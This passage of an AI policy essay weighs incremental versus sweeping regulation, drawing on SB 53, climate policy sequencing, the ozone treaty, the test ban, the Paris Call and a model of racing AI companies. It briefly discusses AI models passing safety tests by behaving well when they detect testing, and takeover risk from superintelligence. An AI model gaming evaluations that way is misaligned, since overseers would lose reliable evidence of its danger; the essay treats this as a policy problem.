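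Karnofsky now thinks companies can help most by adopting more protections that don't slow them down, because governments can then require those protections of everyone. This is a realistic account of how SB 53 came about, but it also explains why a law might require only what companies already do. A pause slows a company down by definition, so legislators who wait for companies to adopt it first may wait indefinitely. Karnofsky thought regulators might conclude from Anthropic's retreat either that companies' recommendations to the rest of the industry were empty, or that companies could not keep the risk low without regulation.

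### Why the record cannot settle the dispute

The remaining question is Christiano's, whether the policies made strong regulation more or less likely. Events since 2023 cannot answer it directly. Suppose the policies doubled the chance of a strong federal law by the end of 2026, from 5 to 10 percent, or halved it, from 20 to 10 percent. In both cases, the chance of having no such law by then was 90 percent, so its absence does not favor either possibility. The outcome is at best evidence about p1, the chance with the policies, and not about p0, the chance without them.

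If a law had passed, it would have been just as hard to tell whether the company policies had helped, because supporters could say the policies had prepared the way for the law and critics could say they had delayed it. The policies' effect was also hard to isolate because presidents and governors had their own views on regulation, companies lobbied, and models became far more capable.

The reasons politicians give are more useful evidence. If company policies had blocked SB 1047, Newsom might have cited them as a sufficient alternative. Instead, he objected in his veto message that the bill singled out the largest models, whether or not their use was risky. Together with the legislature's reasons for SB 53, this modestly supports the hopeful reading, at least in California. These stated reasons do not show what lobbyists told politicians in private, or which stronger bills nobody proposed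 because the companies seemed to be acting.

Anthropic's behaviour over SB 1047 is harder to interpret. In July 2024 it asked legislators to give developers more freedom to design their own safety plans and to penalise them mainly when a catastrophe resulted. Legislators made many of the changes, and Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Having its own policy may have made the company more willing to accept a law, but it also gave Anthropic a weaker model for regulation to propose instead of the original bill.

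Europe provides a rough comparison. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before scaling policies existed, and the later code for general-purpose models borrowed heavily from them. Developers that sign the code promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This comes closer to a promise to stop than anything in SB 53, although the companies still do much of the judging. Legislators can therefore adopt the format of a company framework without accepting its weakest terms. But Europe regulates many products more strictly than the United States does, so we cannot infer from the difference how American law would have developed without the policies.

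Some critics argue that in 2023 the AI safety movement put too much of its effort, both people and money, into model tests and company policies, when it could have campaigned for direct limits on AI. Karnofsky agrees that the prospects for strict regulation seemed near their peak that year. If p0 was ever high, it was probably then. But he takes the later loss of interest as a sign that a campaign for an immediate pause would have done even worse, while the critics see a missed opportunity. Even if the critics are right, the fault would lie mainly in how campaigners spent their time.

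### The White House Accord

A newer voluntary scheme may give clearer evidence. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration calls AI in general "super intelligence". According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

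All six companies, counting SpaceX's AI business xAI, had already published safety frameworks, so the main addition is the outside auditor. This improves on the state laws, since California dropped its audit requirement, and few companies had offered regular outside audits on their own. The value of the audits will depend on the standards, which come a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. The companies made these commitments voluntarily, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

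The accord could help Congress pass a stronger law by giving auditors experience and showing that companies can afford them. It could also be used to forestall such a law, although supporters can still point out that the six companies in the accord do not include Microsoft or Amazon, which also train large models.

The new Congress will meet in January, just as the first deadlines pass. If opponents of the federal bills cite the accord as a reason to remove mandatory audits, that will be more direct evidence of forestalling than anything in the history of scaling policies. If the sponsors instead write the accord's standards into their bills and add penalties, they will repeat what California did with company frameworks in 2025.

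## When small steps lead to stronger ones

If Congress writes the accord's standards into law, a weak measure will have helped bring about a stronger one (p1 above p0 in the break-even condition). Climate researchers call it *policy sequencing* when a government chooses early policies partly for how well they will lower the obstacles to later, stricter ones.

### How an early policy lowers the obstacles

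Many economists think a carbon price is the cheapest way to cut emissions, but few governments began with one. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) explains that the first climate policies are in some ways the hardest to pass, because they threaten powerful industries and no strong interest group yet supports them. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner's *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* says that California and the European Union dealt with this by supporting clean technologies first. That made the technologies cheaper and created businesses that wanted the policies to continue.

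*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) lists four obstacles to strict climate policy: its cost, opposition from the groups that would lose, agencies that lack the necessary skills, and the fear that other countries will do nothing. At any moment, the tightest of these constraints limits how strict a policy can be.

Suppose a policy's strictness is scored from 0 to 100. Cost limits it to 50, the agency's skills limit it to 30, and political opposition limits it to 20, so the government starts at 20. If this first policy creates enough supporters to raise the political limit to 60, the next policy can reach 30, the limit set by the agency's skills. If the first policy instead trains the agency but leaves the opposition unchanged, the next policy will still be limited to 20. An early step therefore has to raise the lowest limit, or at least one that will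 soon be the lowest.

Germany's support for solar power eased several limits on stronger policy at once. In 2000, solar electricity needed a subsidy of around €500 per megawatt-hour. A guaranteed price gave manufacturers a protected market in which to improve, and costs eventually fell close to those of fossil power. The owners and makers of the new equipment became a political force. Germany's environment ministry, founded after the Chernobyl accident to deal mainly with nuclear safety, learned energy policy by running the subsidies. In the early 2000s, Germany aimed to get 20 percent of its electricity from renewables by 2020. It later raised that target to 30 percent and added a target of at least 80 percent by 2050.

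The subsidies also caused trouble because nobody had capped the number of new solar projects. In 2013 the surcharge that paid for them jumped from €35.90 to €52.70 per megawatt-hour. The government then moved towards auctions to hold down the price. By 2016 it had also fully or partly exempted more than 2,100 companies from the surcharge, which together used about a quarter of Germany's electricity. The exemptions probably saved the policy, but they also gave those companies an advantage they would want to keep.

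In California, renewable energy companies that had grown up under earlier policies helped defeat a 2010 ballot measure against the state's climate rules. A solar company can expect to earn more when the rules on fossil fuels get stricter. Hellman's early winners in the former communist countries behaved differently because the next reform would have ended their profits.

Pahle and colleagues also suggest that a patchwork of state rules can hamper business enough to make a national government act. State AI laws have had roughly this effect on Congress, though most of the resulting bills would override the state laws.

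### Whether the early steps cause the later ones

At the least, stronger climate policies often follow weaker ones. Grist's *Want a global carbon price?* reports that nearly two-thirds of 54 jurisdictions with a carbon price before 2013 had first adopted a policy to promote renewable energy. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, found a consistent pattern of policy sequences leading to carbon pricing across the G20 and 18 other large emitters.

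But subsidies are easier to pass than taxes, so they would usually come first even if they did nothing to help pass the taxes. To show that they helped, a researcher would also need to look at governments that passed subsidies but never adopted a carbon price. Pahle and colleagues sensibly ask researchers to identify the obstacle, explain exactly how the earlier policy reduced it, and show that a stricter policy followed as a result, though they admit this is very hard. They also warn that early policies can crowd out carbon pricing or lock in an inefficient path, partly because subsidies are difficult to withdraw.

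Starting with mild policies does not remove the need for strict rules later, so it does not justify postponing them indefinitely. *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, by Luo, Peng and colleagues, uses a model of the US economy and finds that a country that begins with subsidies still needs penalties of similar size afterwards. *What About Emissions?*, a newsletter article on such models, estimates that if the penalties arrive within ten years, the carbon price in 2050 would have to be only 11 percent higher than without the delay to keep total emissions the same.

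### Swiss voters and the petrol tax

*Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy* (Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues, 2023) examined whether voters who have benefited from earlier policies are more willing to accept a carbon tax. The researchers surveyed 1,511 Swiss voters in June 2021, around the time of a referendum on a stricter climate law. Each person rated four pairs of imaginary policy packages, giving each package a score from 1 to 5. The researchers randomly varied the emissions target, the taxes on petrol, heating oil, meat and flights, and the use of the revenue. They also asked people whether existing rewards for climate-friendly behaviour had influenced them personally, and looked up how many electric-car charging stations each person's municipality had.

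| Group of voters | Average rating with no petrol tax | Average rating with the highest tax |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier rewards had not influenced them | 3.04 | 2.66 |
| Earlier rewards had influenced them | 3.16 | 3.09 |
| No charging stations in the municipality | 3.16 | 2.86 |
| 2.56 stations per square kilometre | 2.94 | 2.89 |

The highest tax, 0.56 francs a litre, hardly bothered people who said that earlier rewards had influenced them. They rated packages with this tax 0.43 points higher than the other group did. Across all the taxes, a large increase in reported influence (two standard deviations) went with a 0.24-point rise in support.

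The result for charging stations is much weaker. In places with many stations, the tax made little difference to support, but mainly because people there were less keen on the packages without it. At the highest tax, support in the two groups differed by only 0.03 points.

The experiment randomised the taxes but not the earlier benefits, so Montfort and colleagues call their main results correlations. People who like climate policy might both notice its rewards and accept its taxes. But the link was strongest among right-wing voters, which makes general sympathy for climate policy a less likely explanation. Those furthest to the right averaged 3.6 to 3.7 if earlier rewards had strongly influenced them and 2 to 2.3 if they had not. Right-wing voters who change their behaviour in response to such rewards may still be unusual in other ways.

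In the carbon tax experiments, hearing about a nudge lowered support for the tax. The results may differ because the Swiss programmes had given some people a practical way to avoid paying it. The programmes had not helped enough people for the climate law to pass, and 51.6 percent of voters rejected it that June. Two years later, 59.1 percent approved another law, which relied on subsidies.

### The ozone treaty

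The Montreal Protocol is probably the best example of an international agreement that began modestly and became strict. It deals with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. These chemicals release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation.

The earliest measures to protect the ozone layer did not lead smoothly to stronger ones. In 1978 the United States banned most spray cans that used CFCs. Public interest then faded, other uses grew, and the government dropped its plans for further limits. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits.

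In Montreal in September 1987, governments agreed to freeze the consumption of five CFCs and halve it by 1998. Because CFCs survive for decades, the amount of chlorine in the upper atmosphere would have kept rising under these limits. But in 1990 governments agreed to end the use of these CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to the start of 1996 for developed countries. They later extended the controls to other chemicals, including some of the substitutes for CFCs.

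Normally, a change to a treaty binds only the countries that ratify it. The Montreal Protocol has a faster procedure, called an adjustment, for chemicals it already covers. Governments first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits for every member, including those that voted against. Under rules agreed in 1990, the majority must include most of the developed countries voting and most of the developing ones. In practice, governments have always reached consensus, but no country could count on a veto in bargaining. Adding a new chemical still requires ratification.

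The Montreal Protocol's expert panels review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. Many members of the technology panel have come from companies that use the chemicals, so they knew which substitutes worked. Countries in the treaty had to stop trading CFCs with countries outside it, which made it costly to stay out. In 1990 the treaty countries created a fund to pay the extra costs of developing countries. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

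DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had long opposed regulation, but it came to support international limits in 1986 and announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Customers would buy its more expensive substitutes in large quantities only if governments restricted CFCs everywhere, so a stricter treaty meant a bigger market for DuPont.

The treaty's design deserves only part of the credit. British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and measurements in 1987 tied it to chlorine. Governments might have tightened almost any agreement after those findings. The adjustment procedure and the panels allowed them to tighten this one in three years, and again later.

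### The partial test ban

In 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating an end to all nuclear tests. They could not agree on how to check for underground explosions, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering up to three inspections a year on its territory and the United States was asking for seven. That August they instead signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

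The three countries moved their tests underground. Well over half of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place after the treaty. Governments did not adopt a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it is still not in force because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. The United States and China never have, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Critics of the partial treaty say it removed the public pressure for a full ban. In the 1950s people had worried about radioactive fallout, especially strontium-90 in milk and children's teeth. Underground tests released much less fallout. The historian Paul Boyer found that 64 percent of Americans called nuclear war the country's most urgent problem in 1959, and only 16 percent did in 1964. But he gave several reasons for the change, including the Vietnam War, which took up activists' attention from the mid-1960s. Relations between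 the superpowers had also improved after the Cuban missile crisis. The treaty very likely contributed to the decline, but nobody can say how much.

The treaty also strengthened the people who wanted to keep testing. American military leaders supported it on conditions that included a vigorous programme of underground tests. President Kennedy accepted, which gave the weapons laboratories a promise of continued work.

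Defenders reply that no comprehensive ban was available in 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about both the number of inspections and how they would work, and a treaty needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Suppose a comprehensive ban was worth 100 and ending most fallout was worth 30. By the break-even condition, the partial treaty did net harm only if it lowered the chance of a comprehensive ban by more than 30 percentage points, so that chance must have been above 30 percent to begin with. The critics could therefore be right about public pressure and still be wrong about the treaty. Someone who thinks fallout was minor compared with the arms race might value ending most of it at 5, and then the critics have a reasonable case.

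Its members had little chance to correct the omission later, because any amendment needed the approval of all three original members. At a conference in January 1991, other countries proposed turning the treaty into a comprehensive ban, but the United States and Britain blocked the change.

### Why one tightened and the other did not

| Feature | Montreal Protocol | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|
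| A built-in way to tighten | A two-thirds vote can bind every member | Each of the three original members has a veto |
| Winners from stricter rules | Companies that sell substitutes | Few, while weapons laboratories gained from the tests that remained |
| A visible remaining problem | Scientists measure the ozone hole every year | Underground tests spread little fallout |
| Information that accumulates | Panels report regularly to governments that can act | Detection improved, but no scheduled decision depended on it |

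Better information alone did little to bring about a full ban on nuclear tests. From the 1960s, improved seismograph networks made underground tests much easier to detect, which weakened the main technical objection to a ban. But governments that wanted to keep testing could ignore this work for three decades before negotiators used it in the monitoring system for the 1996 treaty.

Two cases are too few to show which feature mattered most, and a more basic difference may explain much of the outcome. Refrigerators work almost as well with other coolants, but generals thought nothing could replace a tested warhead. The most capable AI models are more like warheads, because governments see them as a source of national power and developers have no safe substitute of equal value to sell. AI agreements will therefore probably be harder to tighten than the ozone treaty, even if they copy its procedures.

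### Foundations for AI rules

Dickens considered how each of several light measures might lead to something stronger. Four could serve as foundations, though they do not all supply the same features.

*Incident reporting* accumulates information and can draw attention to the problem that remains, but the public will see that problem only if governments publish enough. California keeps individual reports confidential but must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. The summary may be too vague to alarm anyone. Dickens also thinks that reporting depends too much on luck, because an incident may not happen, may go unnoticed, or may come too late. The break-in at Hugging Face did influence Congress, but people didn't learn of it from an annual summary.

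Whistleblower protection closes part of this gap. A company has reason to classify an embarrassing event as minor, and an employee who disagrees can tell a regulator. Dickens calls such protection a free win but expects it to have little effect on extinction risk.

*Monitoring of computing hardware* means tracking who has large numbers of advanced AI chips and, in stronger versions, what they use them for. Dickens could not see what disclosing large training runs would achieve on its own. The test ban suggests that it could help later negotiations. In 1963, the superpowers would have had less to argue about over inspections if they had trusted their instruments. Likewise, governments that can already count each other's chips would have one less obstacle to negotiating a limit. Building this capacity takes years, so it is worth starting before a limit is politically possible.

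*State evaluation institutes*, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, build the kind of skill that California's air quality agency had before it took on climate policy. Dickens adds that such a body settles in advance who will oversee companies if a later law requires oversight. His main worry is that tests stop working when a model can detect that it is being tested. If a dangerous model passes by behaving well during the test, publishing the result would make the danger less visible, much as moving explosions underground did. The results also need to go to someone who must respond to them, as the ozone panels' reports did.

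Germany's solar subsidies built an industry that gained from them, but none of these four measures benefits many people or firms. They mostly improve knowledge and skill. If political opposition is now the main obstacle to stronger law, the measures will lead to it only if something they reveal, or an election, changes people's minds.

### The Paris Call

Governments and companies made many of the same promises at a meeting French President Macron hosted on November 9, 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies, and was still open to new endorsements. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, including Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also listed nine companies, but not the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

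The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive results in a standard format, with a shared public repository. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training. They also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives them wide discretion to decline. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers. The signatories made no promises on serious incidents, but recognised the value of better reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

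The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The Paris Call's lack of limits does not by itself rule out a stronger agreement later. The Vienna Convention had no limits either, and the Montreal Protocol followed two and a half years later. But the Vienna Convention was a binding treaty that required regular meetings and included a procedure for adding protocols. The Paris Call has no schedule of meetings and no procedure for turning evaluation results into stricter commitments. It also gives non-signatories little reason to join, since signatories did not agree to restrict trade with them or offer them money.

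The declaration's most useful promise is probably the shared repository. If governments could compare test results for the leading models over several years, they would have better grounds for setting a common limit, and a dangerous trend would be harder to deny. The declaration also lists loss of control and dangerous misuse as continuing risks, so politicians who signed it cannot easily present the problem as solved.

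They could still present it as sufficient for now. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. The Paris signatories cited that call as groundwork but promised less. The weaker text had the advantage that leading developers would sign it. Whether it helps the September proposals or replaces them may depend on what governments do with it next.

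Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, did not sign in Paris, but both belong to the G20, so a proposal there would reach them. However, the G20 works by consensus, so either country could block it.

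## When a discontinuous strategy is justified

The organisers of the Paris Call persuaded leading developers to sign by asking little of them. A government that wanted binding limits on AI could instead propose a complete treaty, and the member of Congress could hold out for a licence. Either attempt might achieve nothing or leave things worse than before.

### How likely success has to be

Let G again be the value of the better regime, and let F be the value of what a failed attempt leaves behind. Let L be what small steps would yield over the same period, including any chance that they lead to the better regime later. An attempt that succeeds with probability q has an expected value of qG + (1 − q)F. As long as L lies between F and G, the attempt is worth making when

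q > (L − F)/(G − F).

Suppose G is 100 and L is 30. If a failed attempt wastes a few years and leaves the country at 10, the attempt is justified only if success is more than 22 percent likely. If failure causes a backlash that leaves the country much worse off than before, at −50, success must be more than 53 percent likely.

| Situation | Small steps yield (L) | Failure leaves (F) | Success must be likelier than |
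|---|---|---|---|
| Failure wastes some time | 30 | 10 | 22% |
| Failure causes a backlash | 30 | −50 | 53% |
| Small steps remain fully available after failure | 30 | 30 | 0% |
| Small steps are losing their value | 15 | 10 | 6% |
| A later attempt is also possible | 44 | 10 | 38% |

A campaigner who proposes a ban but also supports every useful smaller bill loses little if the ban fails, so even a slim chance of success justifies trying. The threshold matters when pursuing the ban means giving up smaller steps, for example by voting down a weaker bill.

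People often argue for haste because a window is closing, and the effect on the threshold depends on which option is disappearing. If small steps will soon stop working, perhaps because the industry is growing too powerful, L falls and so does the threshold. The last row shows a country that could take small steps now and still try the large change later, with a 20 percent chance of success and no loss if it fails. Small steps are then worth 30 + 0.2 × 70, or 44, which raises the threshold to 38 percent. If the later chance disappears, the threshold returns to 22 percent.

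A crisis can raise q, the chance of success, but it can also make the law that passes worse. Suppose an AI accident raises q from 15 to 30 percent, above the 22 percent threshold that justifies an attempt. If the hurried law is worth only 60 instead of 100, the threshold rises to 40 percent, so the attempt is still a mistake.

The United States made an attempt of this kind in 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons and knew its monopoly would not last. Its Baruch Plan would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, after which the United States would have given up its bombs. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb and refused. The terms made refusal likely, since they removed the Soviet veto over punishments and let the Americans keep their weapons until the controls worked. But the failure probably did little harm, because no smaller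 agreement was close in 1946 and smaller ones were still possible. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, and the partial test ban followed in 1963.

### Learning on the way or passing everything together

After 1989, economists argued about whether the former communist countries should reform step by step or all at once. In *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (1995), Mathias Dewatripont and Gérard Roland analysed this choice for a country that does not know whether its reforms will work. When a country reforms step by step, the first reform provides information about the rest, and if the results are bad, the country can turn back more easily than it could from a complete package.

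An invented example shows how much a country can gain by testing a reform before completing it. Suppose an AI inspectorate and a licensing rule only work together, and there is an even chance that the pair will succeed and bring a benefit of 60. If the pair fails, the country will repeal both reforms, at a loss of 20. Passing both at once therefore has an expected value of 30 − 10, or 20. Suppose instead that the country starts with the inspectorate, which brings a loss of 4 while it stands alone but reveals whether the pair would succeed. If the pair would fail, the country repeals only the inspectorate, at a loss of 5, so the expected value is 30 − 2.5 − 4, or 23.5. The gradual route reduces the expected loss from repeal by 7.5, so it is better as long as the halfway stage loses less than that.

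Gradual reform can also start a process that voters would otherwise refuse. If the chance of success is only 20 percent, adopting the whole package at once is worth −4 and the gradual route is worth +4. The advantage disappears if people learn nothing about the second reform from the first, or if the halfway stage does too much damage. In the countries Hellman studied, the early winners also used that stage to block the remaining reforms.

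The main political argument for a package is that it can pass when its parts would fail. Suppose there are three equal groups of voters and three laws, and each law makes a different group 4 better off and the other two 1 worse off. Each law would lose two to one on its own, but all three together would leave every group 2 better off. The House draft's trade of preemption for safety rules was a small package of this sort.

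A government would learn a good deal about licensing from running an inspectorate, because both depend on measuring what a model can do. It would learn much less about superintelligence, since a safe result from a weaker system may not carry over to a stronger one. A legislature can also repeal a ban, whereas the escape of a superintelligent system from human control could not be undone. Someone who values the option of turning back might therefore want to ban development first and relax the ban later.

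### When more becomes possible than usual

The chance of a large reform changes over time. Political scientists use the term *critical juncture* for a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) gives a version of this definition and stresses that such a period can end with no change at all. Someone who studies only the junctures that produced revolutions will therefore overestimate q.

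Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises forecasts in which AI gradually takes power away from people without serious opposition from society. He expects people to organise for and against AI, and thinks that trends may reverse or that a single catastrophe may permanently redirect them. The biggest disruption might come from the expectation of superintelligence, before anyone has built it. Jedlička illustrates these possibilities with history but does not estimate how likely they are. If he is right, the best political opportunity could arrive before the worst technical danger, and campaigners who wait for proof of the danger could miss it.

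Junctures are much easier to recognise afterwards. The Hugging Face break-in and the November election may have created one in the United States, but nobody will know until the new Congress has passed a strong law or failed to. Drafting a bill in advance makes sense because it takes little effort and reduces the risk of a hurried one. Giving up a useful law today because a juncture might come is much riskier.

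### Why racing companies may not slow down

Jedlička repeats the standard example of a bank that fails only because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. AI companies may similarly be racing because each expects the others to. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that would both be better off slowing down but may never do so.

Each company chooses at every moment how fast to improve its AI, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Safety, which could mean alignment research or the readiness of institutions, improves at a fixed speed g that is less than one. There is no danger while the more capable company's AI is no further along than safety. Above that line there is a risk of disaster, which never falls as the gap widens, and a disaster ends both companies' profits for good. Until then, a company with capability A whose rival has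 capability B earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB),

where α is larger than β. Its own progress raises its profit, and its rival's progress lowers it.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with pacing, in which two equally advanced companies on the safety line advance exactly as fast as safety does. They express the danger of racing as λ, the constant risk that would make racing from the safety line as unattractive as the actual risk makes it.

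| Danger of racing (λ) | What the companies can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and safety improves at half of full speed, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. With λ at 0.9, either outcome is possible. Relative to current profit, each company's future profits are worth 0.40 if two level companies pace and 0.345 if they race. But if one company has a slight lead and its rival will race whatever happens, the leader gets 0.345 by racing too and 0.340 by slowing down until the rival catches up. The leader therefore keeps racing, although both companies would gain from pacing.

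Better safety research helps by widening the range of risks at which companies can settle into pacing and narrowing the range at which racing persists. But racing remains possible even if safety improves at almost full speed. A company that races then rises above the safety line very slowly, so both the advantage and the extra risk of racing shrink.

If the risk rises steadily with the distance above the line, racing can persist up to a slope of about 7.5 when safety improves at half of full speed, and up to about 4.8 at nine tenths of full speed. The limit never falls below 4. The slope in the example is 6.4, so faster safety research alone would eventually make permanent racing unprofitable. If the slope were 3, faster research would never be enough, and the companies would have to change course together.

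If AI is already far above the safety line, both companies prefer to keep racing, because waiting for safety would take too long and their existing models would stay dangerous during the pause. With a constant risk of 0.9 above the line, they reach this point when racing through the waiting period would raise their profits by about 13 percent. That is a fairly small head start, which gives some formal support to the argument about a closing window.

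Transparency can make pacing easier to sustain. A company that sees its rival's progress only after a delay cannot respond until the rival has built a lead. With the same constant risk, pacing breaks down if a company can secretly gain a lead that raises its profit by more than about 36 percent. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a benefit in outside evaluators who work inside the companies and track models before release. But if each company expects the other to race, racing remains stable however short the delay is, so evaluators alone do not bring about pacing.

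The model simplifies the race to two companies with the same top speed. Improving AI costs them nothing, they cannot speed up safety research, and they know exactly where the safety line is. Real companies disagree about the risk, and one that thinks the risk is very low will race whatever the others do. On the other hand, Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, and executives who also cared about the harm to everyone else would slow down more readily.

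Gradual reforms such as evaluators and safety research are useful preparation, but the companies may keep racing unless something changes everyone's expectations at once. A law could do that without being drastic in other respects, since companies that pace themselves still improve their models.

### A ban, a speed limit or resilience

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by MIRI's leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that developers train AI systems without knowing what goals the systems acquire. It also argues that tests on a weak system cannot show how a stronger one will behave once it can overpower people, and that there would be no second try. In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft treaty under which the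 United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs and tracks AI chips.

If this account of the danger is right, even a small chance of success justifies campaigning for a ban. Suppose small steps end in disaster most of the time and are worth −60, while a failed campaign is worth −70. If G is 100, the campaign needs only a 6 percent chance of success to be the better choice. MIRI's supporters can therefore justify it without being optimistic about politics, as long as they are right that small steps would fail.

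In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, nobody could develop AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also require the United States to seek international agreements that prevent superintelligence everywhere.

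Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment after the pause. The member of Congress who wants a licence would therefore get something close to it. The bill's definition could cause trouble, because a court might decide that some models already on sale meet it by matching people across a broad enough range of tasks. Cappelletti described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, and President Trump could still veto it after Democrats take over. But supporters give up little by sponsoring it as long as they also vote for weaker bills, and employees at several leading AI companies have endorsed it.

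Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks AI can be built safely, wants its benefits, and fears that authoritarian states would build it first if others paused. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible. He instead proposes a law that would slow companies down, especially when they use AI to build better AI.

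Under this law, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one (Parekh, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, 2026). Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days, which could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). If a new generation of models took four months to develop, the legal wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 50 to 75 percent, and Anthropic's by at most about 12 percent. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with their older models.

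The stronger part of the plan would let the government stop a company's training run even before release. Parekh's *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* explains that Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers blocking models that reach a dangerous capability without matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh considers the result close to a licence to train. It is also close to pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's sense, since capabilities could advance only as far as safety allowed. A fixed wait, by contrast, ends on schedule even if no one has made progress on safety.

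Amodei's plan is therefore a bigger change than its rejection of a pause suggests. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that he wants federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed, which would also leave room for stricter rules later. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people but, as Parekh points out, proposed no government enforcement. If each company still expects the others to race, a shared aim like this may not change what any of them does.

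Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about state laws and keeping companies liable for harm, but thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are far from adequate. A company that tries to lead the industry on safety also speeds up the industry's progress towards superintelligence. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether careful engineering can make superintelligence safe, which Amodei believes and MIRI denies.

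Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects on society will depend on how fast people and organisations can change. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, restricting a few leading companies gives limited protection, and society needs defences that work whoever built the model. They want a broad set of defences centred on resilience, and serious reform of the institutions people rely on for stability.

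They accept that slowing change can buy valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, as when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor had gone further in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), warning that drastic measures against superintelligence could make matters much worse if AI turns out to be controllable in the way earlier technologies were. For instance, restricting AI to a few trusted developers would concentrate power in their hands and leave everyone exposed if one of them failed.

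If this warning is right, F is lower, and perhaps G is too. If a successful ban is worth less than what good institutions and resilience would have achieved, G is below L and the attempt isn't justified, however likely it is to succeed. MIRI's supporters could reply that resilience helps against cyberattacks and misuse but offers little protection against a system that can outwit the defenders.

Evidence can help us judge how soon AI could take over AI research. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that frontier agents produced. Kapoor's team plans to repeat the tests with better models. If agents begin to pass, the argument for a speed limit or a ban becomes more urgent, because institutions would have less time to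 adapt. If agents keep failing while their other abilities improve, the case for gradual reform gets stronger.

### How a large change can become a trap

Large steps can cause lock-in just as small ones can. The agency in the Sanders-Casar bill would monitor frontier AI at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of superintelligent systems. An international ban would need inspectors with access to data centres around the world. A government that controlled such a body might use it to stop its rivals and exempt itself. Popper's worry that concentrated power drives away critics would then apply.

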